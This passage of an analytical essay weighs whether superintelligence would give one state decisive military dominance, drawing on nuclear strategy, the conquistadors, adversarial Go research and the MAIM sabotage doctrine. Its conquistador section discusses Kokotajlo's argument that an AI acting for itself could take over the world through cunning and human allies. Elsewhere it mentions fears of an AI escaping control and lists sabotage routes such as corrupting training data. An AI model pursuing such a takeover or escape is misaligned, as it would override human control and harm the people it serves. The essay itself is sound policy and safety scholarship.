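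A superintelligence might also change the game. If AI made surveillance drones cheap enough to check all ten tunnels, the attacker would succeed every time. The attacker might also break into the computer that assigns the tunnels, or bribe a crew member. It could also strike without warning, when nobody is hiding. Pimpale considers this the most feasible kind of attack, because in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons and only a few submarines would be hidden.

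The rival can adapt too. It can keep some launchers on the road all year, though this wears them out faster and raises the risk of accidents. It can also dig more tunnels. With 30 tunnels, two searches succeed only about 7 percent of the time, and the attacker needs six searches to get back to 20 percent. The outcome then depends on whether a tunnel costs more than a search, which is Pimpale's argument about cost again.

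Weisiger's case against easy victories draws on the game-theoretic idea of a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among several moves at random, with fixed odds, so that an opponent cannot know which one to prepare for. He argues that even a perfect intelligence would "lose a significant portion of the time" against adversaries who fight this way. His example is the German attack on France in 1940, which succeeded because the Germans deceived the French and British about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had realized sooner and sent more troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. An AGI might have identified the attack as the best available gamble, but it could still have failed.

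Weisiger is right that unpredictability limits what intelligence can achieve, but the limit may be high. An attacker that can check nine tunnels out of ten will succeed 90 percent of the time against the best possible hiding plan. In chess, where nothing is hidden, computers now almost always beat the best human players, and being unpredictable helps the humans little. How much luck matters in war depends on the number of tunnels, sensors and warheads.

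His argument is therefore much stronger for nuclear forces than for ordinary armies. A state could probably win a conventional war by winning 80 percent of its battles, but if it found only 80 percent of its rival's nuclear launchers, it could lose dozens of cities to the rest.

### The conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks history shows that a modest advantage can be enough for conquest. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, he describes three examples from the early sixteenth century.

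Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Within about two years he had taken Tenochtitlán, the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting, took him hostage and ruled through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, although the states he fought had more cannon than he did in some battles.

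Kokotajlo argues that better weapons cannot explain all this. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. They knew when they could break a promise and which groups they could turn against each other, while their opponents often misjudged them badly. The Inca emperor, for instance, seems not to have expected Pizarro to kidnap him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over the world without godlike technology if its advantage in cunning were about as large as the conquistadors' was. He is writing about an AI that acts for itself, but the same reasoning would apply to a state that took an AI's advice.

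The essay relied on encyclopedia articles, and Kokotajlo said at the start that he was not a historian. Readers objected that he had underrated disease and native allies, which historians weigh heavily. For example, Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) attributes the Spanish victories to epidemics, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons far more than to the genius of a few commanders.

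Kokotajlo's own figures support the historians on the importance of allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1 percent of his force, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. This was arguably a revolt against Aztec rule that a small group of foreigners joined and later profited from. Responding to a similar objection, Kokotajlo said that an AI would also have allies, and that its war might look like a conflict between human factions, one of which was following its advice. This is fair, but it changes what the example shows, because Cortés fought an empire whose subjects already wanted to leave it, rather than a united opponent of superior size.

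The evidence on disease is more mixed. Kokotajlo points out that smallpox arrived only after the Spaniards had killed the emperor and fled Tenochtitlán, that it also killed their allies, and that a large army still defended the city at the end. In Peru, however, an epidemic and a civil war were under way when Pizarro arrived. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, which makes his the best of the three cases for Kokotajlo's argument, but Afonso was trying to take ports, not whole empires. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion had not changed.

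The evidence for Spanish cunning is also questionable, because much of it comes from Spaniards. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that their letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. Since they were writing to justify themselves, they had reason to exaggerate how cleverly they had managed everyone else.

The cases do support part of the reply. Opponents who had never met such an enemy failed to adapt in time, even though some learned a good deal. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But he could not retake the capital, and his support dwindled.

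But Cortés was able to recover from failure. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlán with heavy losses, and he spent months gathering allies before he returned. The Aztecs had no way to strike Spain. A state that failed this badly when trying to disarm a nuclear rival would face nuclear retaliation and would not be able to try again.

### What a smarter side might still be unable to work out

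Critics who grant that superintelligence would be extremely capable still think it would fail to solve some of the attacker's problems. RAND (2020) says one could argue on technical grounds that advanced AI would still struggle with limited data and with limits from information theory. Under such limits, analysis can extract information from data but cannot add any. If one real launcher and four decoys look identical to every sensor the attacker has, the best possible guess is right one time in five. To do better, a superintelligence would have to find a difference that a sensor could detect, and a good enough decoy might not have one.

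Sometimes the attacker cannot safely collect the data. Winter-Levy gives the example of malware aimed at nuclear command networks, where a test on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear attack. To learn enough for a realistic simulation, the attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, which increases the risk that the rival discovers the intrusion. A superintelligence might be much better at avoiding discovery, but it would still have to act on incomplete information.

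Geist goes further and suggests that some of these problems may be impossible to compute. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the computation it needs grows so quickly with the problem's size that no realistic computer could finish it. Suppose a rival has 30 launchers and each could be in any of ten places. There are 10³⁰ possible arrangements, and a computer that examined a trillion of them every second would need about 30 billion years to check them all.

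In the same example, an attacker could get around the difficulty if each launcher hides independently, because it could then treat them one at a time and consider only 300 places. When an attacker can't divide a problem up, it can often find a good approximate answer quickly, as delivery companies do when they plan routes. Intractability would protect the rival only when the parts of the problem depend on each other and a good approximation is not enough. A disarming strike might be such a case, since it has to be nearly perfect.

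Weisiger expects a military AGI, especially a new one, to have weaknesses that a determined opponent could find. The best evidence for this comes from experiments with the board game Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go AI that plays far better than any human, and reported the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into a circular pattern of stones in which KataGo failed to detect that its own group was in danger. Human experts who learned the trick could use it without a computer's help.

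Members of the same team later tested three ways of fixing the problem, including training KataGo against the attack and giving a program a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped new attacks that the researchers trained against the improved programs.

These results bear directly on adaptation, because the stronger player had a chance to respond and the weaker one still found a way to win. They show that being far better on average does not remove exploitable errors. But the attackers could play a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and see what happened each time, a great advantage that a rival state would lack. A state facing a superintelligence would see only some of its behaviour, and might get very few chances to experiment. A general intelligence might also be able to reason about why its opponent was acting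 strangely while the contest was still under way, which KataGo can't do.

A rival that stole a copy of the leader's model could search it for weaknesses, much as the Go researchers did. This gives the leader another reason to guard its model.

In *Verlieren wir den Krieg gegen die KI?*, a newspaper column of September 2026, the military analyst Franz-Stefan Gady rejects the picture of people as passive victims whom a superior machine outmanoeuvres. He starts from a remark by the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, usually shortened to "no plan survives contact with the enemy". Gady argues that designing a brilliant plan and carrying it out quickly is not enough, because something unexpected always happens in war and the commander has to respond to it.

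Gady thinks AI is still at a disadvantage here. He writes that language models reason mostly by induction, learning patterns and working out what probably comes next. After seeing the street wet after rain a hundred times, an inductive reasoner takes a wet street to mean rain. Good commanders, he argues, use abduction, looking for the most plausible explanation of what they see even when it breaks the pattern. They would consider, for example, that a sweeping machine may have just wet the street. He cites Frederick the Great's victory at Leuthen in 1757 and the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940 as cases where commanders won by breaking the rules.

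The column is about warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, but its argument applies equally to a state armed with superintelligence. It has two weaknesses as an objection to the out-adaptation reply. First, its contrast between induction and abduction is a disputable claim about present language models, while the reply concerns superintelligence, which would presumably be better than people at both. Second, its examples support the reply. At Leuthen and in the Ardennes, commanders beat opponents who reasoned less well in an unfamiliar situation, and proponents expect a superintelligence to do the same to everyone.

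Gady's more general point is stronger. He writes that military history has produced no superweapon without an antidote, and that the enemy always affects the outcome. This is a good reason to expect some response, though not necessarily one within the window.

### Evidence from cyberattacks

Weisiger considers cyber operations the most plausible area for AGI to outperform people by a wide margin. Tests of current models support him on attack. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

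However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Nobody cut off the model's access, fed it false information or patched weaknesses after it found them, so the result is very little evidence about who would adapt faster.

The war in Ukraine is a better test of adaptation because Ukraine had active defenders, though it doesn't test AI. Weisiger notes that Russia is a capable cyber power with every reason to use all it has, and that its attacks have not disabled Ukrainian society. But both sides were people using much the same tools, so we can't infer what would happen if one side could find and exploit weaknesses many times faster than the other could repair them. A more useful experiment would have a stronger model attack and a weaker one defend, and let both change their methods as they went.

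## Rivals who act before the lead is decisive

A rival could attack an AGI project while the AI is still in training, rather than wait for a superintelligence to design weapons and then look for countermeasures. Some of the writers who take AI dominance most seriously expect this, so the criticism that AGI strategists overlook the opponent doesn't apply to all of them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

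Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a great power would not stand by while another built a superintelligence alone. The rival would be at the builder's mercy if the builder kept control of the system, and everyone might be in danger if it didn't. Because the rival's survival would be at stake either way, they expect it to sabotage the project or threaten to. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

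They expect the rival to start with quiet measures and escalate if those fail:

1. Spies collect details of the project from its offices, phones and message systems.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Armed forces attack the data centre itself.
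5. The rival threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the "default" because sabotage is much easier than protection. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps to hide an attack. No one can yet defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the rival could still recruit insiders or sabotage the construction.

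They cite two precedents: the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But the United States carried out neither attack, and both rivals built nuclear weapons. The precedents are therefore evidence that people consider preventive attacks, but not that governments launch them.

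### Whether MAIM escapes the charge

MAIM is not determinist about who will rule. A state could have the best AI in the world and come close to superintelligence, yet fail to dominate because another government chose to intervene. But the rival accepts the risk of intervening because it expects superintelligence to be decisive if nobody interferes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore allow for the rival's reaction before the leader has superintelligence, but much of the threat's credibility depends on the assumption that reacting afterwards would fail.

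Suppose the rival thinks the leader would dominate it with probability q if left alone. Sabotage would prevent this with probability s and would start a major war with probability r. If the rival considers domination and a major war equally bad, sabotage is worthwhile when:

q × s > r

As an invented example, sabotage might have a 60 percent chance of working and a 10 percent chance of starting a war. A government would then have good reason to attack if it thought superintelligence had more than about a 17 percent chance of being decisive. So MAIM can operate even if superintelligence wouldn't be decisive, as long as the rival thinks it might well be.

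A rival might also act because it fears that the leader will lose control of its AI. Even a government that doubted the leader's armed forces could make good use of superintelligence might want to stop a machine that it expected to escape. This reason still depends on superintelligence being extremely powerful, but not on any state winning or turning it into a working military force.

IAPS splits MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. The claims are that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70 percent), that China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and that the United States then backs down (60 percent). By these estimates, the chance that all three hold is about 25 percent. China's expectations in the first claim could be wrong. Influential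 people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might fail to act against a real threat.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the dominance claim for the sake of argument and use it against racing. Their reasoning about war goes like this:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
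2. States put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A state whose rival is close to superintelligence therefore faces a threat to its survival.
4. It has reason to steal the rival's work or stop the project by force before the advantage exists.
5. Racing to superintelligence therefore carries a serious risk of war between great powers.

If China can spy on the American project, it can keep up and erase the United States' lead, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of this dilemma. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then, they say, the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but its power use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Finally, China might hold back because it thinks it could win, but that requires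 a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman dismiss the first way out too quickly. The United States might race because it expects China to understand later, or because it wants supremacy for its own sake. The fourth step is also open to doubt, since China would be risking nuclear war now to avoid domination later. They answer that China might hope to keep a cyberattack or conventional strike limited. They also cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly ended up fighting, though players in a game do not put their own cities at risk.

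The argument is most effective against people who accept both premises, as Aschenbrenner seems to. Someone who rejects the first premise can avoid the conclusion but loses the main reason for racing.

Katzke and Futerman also deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when:

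10p > 2p + (1 − p)

Holding back is the better choice whenever p, the chance that the rival also holds back, is above one in nine. The threshold is low because the illustration assigns a low payoff to winning alone, on the grounds that the winner would face war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home. If a government valued winning alone at 9, it would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

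To build that trust, each state would have to check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND and Perry World House volume whose editors say its papers do not accept technological determinism. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and inspectors would have to see industrial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognizable. But they are writing about AI in weapons of every kind, and one enormous training project might be easier to spot.

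### Losing the lead to theft or sabotage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the leader would gain a decisive lead. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, a higher standard than usual. They argue that dominance depends on the gap between rivals' capabilities, so no single level need be decisive. For example, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

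The rival could keep the gap small by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security on which only the top levels offer real protection against a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to level four or five. A stolen model is less useful without enough chips to run it, and IAPS thinks this might hold China back. A rival could also train its own system on the answers the leader's model gives to ordinary customers. Sabotage would instead stop the leader while the rival caught up.

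Both tactics affect the first step of the chain, gaining a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that neither settles the matter, since AI might also help companies defend themselves. They also consider whether an intelligence explosion could open a wide gap before anyone could steal the results, but reply that it would make it more likely that no human government stayed in control. This gives the leader good reason to be afraid, but the rival might still lose.

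They too model the race as a game, using numbers only to rank the outcomes. After accounting for the dangers of racing and the doubtful prize, they give each state 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing is still never worse than holding back, so their case for holding back depends on the further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If the rival would hold back with 80 percent probability when the first state does, but with only 30 percent probability when it races, then holding back has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 1.6.

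### Whether the threat is credible

Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks the threat behind MAIM would not be credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats several objections he first made with two RAND colleagues. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, or know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, because both sides would have to stay ready to strike first. He and his colleagues feared this would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

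The point about hundreds of targets is a stronger objection to a missile campaign than to covert sabotage, which might need to disrupt only one training run. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even states at war have rarely done severe, well-targeted damage by cyberattack. If AI projects became secure against hackers and insiders, only the threat of missiles would remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect MAIM to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let states train advanced AI without huge data centres.

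Mazarr's RAND group also objected that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond that a state that carries on must spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and that it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. This is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a determined state, though they also claim that it would deter such a state from trying.

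Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Their argument is partly right, since states would spy on each other and fear sudden breakthroughs with or without a doctrine. They also point out that MAIM relies on prevention, so it can work even if the victim never learns who attacked it. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike Iran, China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

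The rival would also have to know when to act. The Modern War Institute essay on superintelligence and the atomic bomb describes how the United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test. Aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles, and some senior officials still refused to believe the result until they saw more evidence. A superintelligence would leave no such trace. IAPS adds that the leader could expand its computing power and training runs in small steps, so that no single step would seem worth a war.

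Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. The critic David Abecassis argued that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a line need not be precise. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down its power grid. But a rival might not know whether recursion had begun, whereas everyone would notice a grid failure.

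False alarms could therefore be common. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given month that the leader has crossed the line, and the rival's spies raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if it has and 10 percent of the time if it hasn't. Only about 16 percent of their alarms would be correct. Inspections could raise that share, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on them, but the leader would have to let the inspectors in.

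Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If he is right, the rival will struggle to identify when to attack but will also have less reason to attack, since no single step would let the leader dominate. MAIM works best if progress is fast enough to frighten the rival and slow enough for the rival to respond. IAPS thinks a takeoff over months to years would probably meet both conditions.

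### The effect of believing the claim

Karl Mueller, one of Mazarr's co-authors at RAND, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than how close anyone is to building it. Weisiger similarly holds that AGI is destabilizing mainly if leaders accept the claims made for it. Both views are hard to reconcile with technological determinism, since the same machines would lead to war or peace depending on what a few leaders believed about them.

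In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon tries to change what they think. He uses "AGI" for everything from current systems to superintelligence. He compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Whenever a critic suggests a defence, a proponent can imagine an AGI that defeats it, if necessary by brainwashing the other side's leaders. Fearon argues that if proponents may assume any such power, the only rational policy is to destroy advanced AI research everywhere. Racing to build AGI would make no sense, he adds, because no country could trust its own government with that much power.

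He therefore suggests that AGI could not break the laws of physics, predict a general's private coin toss or forecast exactly how a complicated crisis would end. Given these limits, he thinks AGI is unlikely to let a state escape nuclear retaliation, so fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify panic or preventive attack. He concludes flatly that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution", which is a stronger claim than his arguments support. A government that he largely persuaded might still attack, because in the earlier example sabotage was worthwhile for any government that put the chance of domination above 17 percent.

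Fearon doubts a leader would calmly plan a nuclear first strike, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. He thinks the speed of the race adds to the danger by encouraging companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, worries more about a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have progressed. She suggests that faster and more open development could be safer. But racing states have strong reasons for secrecy, so they may develop AI faster without being more open about it.

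Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that a government has little influence over the hype, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims. The Modern War Institute essay likewise suggests that American officials tone down talk of AI wonder weapons. That would be easy to do, but Mueller warns that rivals believe actions over words, and they would still see the data centres going up.

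Official American statements have often favoured a race. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies "win this race". By contrast, a 2025 study cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found no sign in China's public statements or investment that it was racing to AGI.

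Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. He says most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. On this evidence, neither government yet held the belief that would lead it to attack the other's AI projects. Mazarr thinks that could change if either came to expect a single breakthrough that threatened it with strategic defeat.

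## Political will and what military superiority can compel

Suppose no rival sabotages the leading project in time, and the leading state's generals report that they could disarm its rival tomorrow. The state still has to turn that advantage into the political result it wants, which is the fourth step of the chain. Its president has to believe the generals and be willing to give the order, and the people on the other side then have to comply. Winter-Levy complained on 80,000 Hours that the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" combines several different things.

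### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it never attacked the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this to politics and morality. American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), found that talk of preventive war, meaning an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal, was surprisingly common in the early nuclear age. Another historian, Gentile, notes that striking first went against a strong American ideal, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic about it. In August 1950, however, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", and the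 government disowned the speech.

But the United States may have had too few nuclear weapons during its monopoly to test anyone's will. The American figures below are declassified, and the Soviet ones are later estimates.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |

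The early arsenal was even weaker than these numbers indicate. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, none of the 50 bombs of 1948 was assembled, a team of 39 men needed about two days to put one together, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. A president who declined to start that war was showing ordinary prudence, so the objection seems right for the years up to 1948.

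Critics fairly answer that the American nuclear monopoly was weak partly by choice, and that a government set on world domination would have behaved differently from the start. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years and built bombs slowly. President Truman learned the exact size of the stockpile only in April 1947.

The early 1950s are a better test than the monopoly, because by then the United States had roughly ten times as many weapons as the Soviet Union and far better means of delivering them. President Eisenhower still rejected preventive war. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers to suppose that within 24 hours they could destroy the Soviet Union's ability to fight. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he said, describing a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok with no government and no communications.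 pimpale also quotes his remark that there were not "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". That remark is usually dated to 1957, when Soviet bombers could already reach American cities, so it is weak evidence of how he viewed a war without retaliation.

Trachtenberg also argues that American policy grew bolder as rearmament improved the military balance after 1950. That fits Bostrom's view that the restraint came largely from the losses that acting would have brought. The episode is good evidence that leaders will pass up a bloody and uncertain war of conquest, but it can't show what they would do if a disarming strike were almost certain to succeed with few losses.

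### A president and an untested machine

Lalwani asks whether a president would believe officials who told him that an AI system could locate all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty, and whether he would launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on that claim.

His choice depends on how bad failure would be compared with how good success would be. Let G be what he thinks he would gain from a successful strike, L what he would lose from a failed one, and p the chance that the system is right. Striking beats waiting when:

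p > L / (G + L)

If the president thinks a failed strike would be 50 times as bad as a successful one would be good, he needs to be more than 98 percent sure that it would succeed. Peacetime tests would not make him that sure, since China might be saving a way of hiding launchers for a war. If his intelligence chief puts the chance of that at 5 percent, the president can't be more than 95 percent sure, and on these numbers he should wait.

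A leader might not reason this way. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because its intelligence agencies were confident about weapons that did not exist. An AI that had been right about everything else for years could become very hard to doubt, especially for a president who already wanted to act. The critics' argument shows that a careful leader would hesitate, but a less careful one could still attempt domination. That leader would attack whether or not the system worked.

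The calculation also changes if waiting looks dangerous. A president who expects the rival to get its own superintelligence next year is comparing the risk of nuclear war now with possible subjugation later. Winter-Levy thinks the risk of nuclear war would weigh more heavily on most leaders, because they know what such a war would look like but not how bad it would be to live in a world where another state had won the race to AGI.

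### How many surviving warheads would deter

The president's advisers would probably tell him to expect some weapons to survive, because a strike would have to be nearly perfect to destroy them all. Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about whether a few surviving weapons would stop him, as Winter-Levy describes on 80,000 Hours. Most academics who study the question hold that the relative size of the two sides' surviving forces hardly matters. If AI let the United States destroy 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. The other view, called damage limitation, has long been US policy. Its supporters say that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more believable threats.

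The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports the academics' view. General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that the air force could destroy at most 90 percent of the known Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy chose a blockade instead. He was right to worry about unknown weapons, since Soviet forces on the island also had dozens of shorter-range nuclear weapons that Washington had not detected. But Kennedy had a reasonable alternative to attacking, and a leader without one might have accepted the risk from the missiles that survived.

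To see when damage limitation would matter, suppose a state would lose two cities if it struck first, and 20 if it waited and war came anyway. Counting only cities lost, striking first is better when the chance of war is above 10 percent. In a calm year, when the chance is perhaps 1 percent, the expected loss from waiting is a fifth of a city, far less than the two cities the state would certainly lose by striking. A partly effective disarming capability is therefore a poor basis for a deliberate plan to dominate the world. But it could be very dangerous in a severe crisis, as the rival would know.

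Supporters of damage limitation can add that a rival might never launch the missiles that survive a first strike. A rival left with five missiles out of 300 would know that using them would bring the destruction of its own cities, which the attacker had so far spared. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, feared in the 1970s that the Soviet Union could put the United States in this position. The argument is coherent, but the attacker would have to risk its own cities on the self-control of people it had just struck with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says that what counts as "unacceptable damage" is a political question that is very hard to answer in advance. Better AI would change the number of surviving missiles, but it wouldn't settle how many a president could accept.

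### Resolve and the price of a demand

Resolve is how much loss and risk a state will accept for a given aim. Winter-Levy says the "balance of nerves" decides disputes between nuclear powers more than the balance of power does. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. But Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough, which limits what the United States can demand.

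The ceiling exists for threats of every kind. Let v be the value that the target places on what the other side wants, H the harm that the other side threatens, and p the chance that it would really carry out the threat. The target has reason to give in when:

p × H > v

A more powerful weapon raises H, the harm threatened, but it can also lower p, the chance that the threat is carried out, if using the weapon would harm or shame its owner. A 5 percent chance of a harm of 100 gives an expected harm of 5, while a 50 percent chance of a harm of 20 gives 10, so in this example the weaker weapon is more effective for coercion. Seeking world domination also means demanding nearly everything the target has, which makes v, the value of what the target would give up, about as large as it can be.

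The target must also believe that giving in will prevent further demands. A state that disarms has no protection against the next demand. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, died in an uprising that NATO aircraft supported. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. The deal that Aschenbrenner expects China to accept has the same weakness, because China could no longer make the United States keep its side.

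### Nuclear threats and North Korea

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) they examined 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for other states. After they accounted for other differences between the cases, nuclear states were still no more likely to succeed.

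The data leave out some successes, because a weak state may give way before a nuclear power openly threatens it. Nuclear powers may also make harder demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for these effects, but no statistical method can fully account for threats that nobody needed to make. Matthew Kroenig, who studied crises between nuclear-armed states, found in the same year that the side with more warheads won more often, so the question remains open.

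Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants, or could punish the target with few bad consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons allow neither. A drone army that could occupy a port, or a cyberweapon that could switch a power grid off and on again, might allow both. So on their theory, AI weapons could be much better tools of coercion than nuclear weapons have been, at least against states that cannot retaliate.

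North Korea can retaliate, and Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea, which together have about a thousand times its economic output, still can't make it give way on the issues it cares about most. He calls the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed". AI might well increase the economic advantage over North Korea to ten-thousandfold, but the example suggests that this alone would change little, since North Korea's leverage comes from the damage it could do to Seoul. A proponent of the dominance claim would have to show that AI could remove that threat, which returns the argument to the third step.

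### Wars that the stronger side lost

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied about 200 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least about ten times the other's armed forces and population. The stronger side won about 71 percent of them, but its success rate fell steadily from about 88 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to about 45 percent after 1950.

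Arreguín-Toft explains the strong side's losses by how the two sides' strategies interact. Direct strategies target the enemy's armed forces, while indirect ones, such as guerrilla warfare, target the enemy's will to keep fighting. The strong side won about 76 percent of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, and about 37 percent when they used opposite kinds. Wars between opposite kinds drag on, and the strong side gives up first because it usually has less at stake.

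Statistics like these can't show that choosing guerrilla warfare caused the weak to win, since people choose it when the terrain and the population favour it. A ratio of ten to one is also small compared with the advantage proponents expect from superintelligence. Many of the weak sides were colonies or insurgents, so the study is better evidence about ruling a defeated country than about making a nuclear power surrender.

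In Vietnam, American aircraft dropped more than twice the tonnage of bombs that all the Allies dropped in the Second World War. About 58,000 Americans died, while the Vietnamese government later estimated that about 1.1 million communist fighters were killed. The communists nevertheless kept fighting until the Americans withdrew. In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001. The Taliban retook Kabul twenty years later as the Americans left. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated that the war had cost $2.3 trillion.

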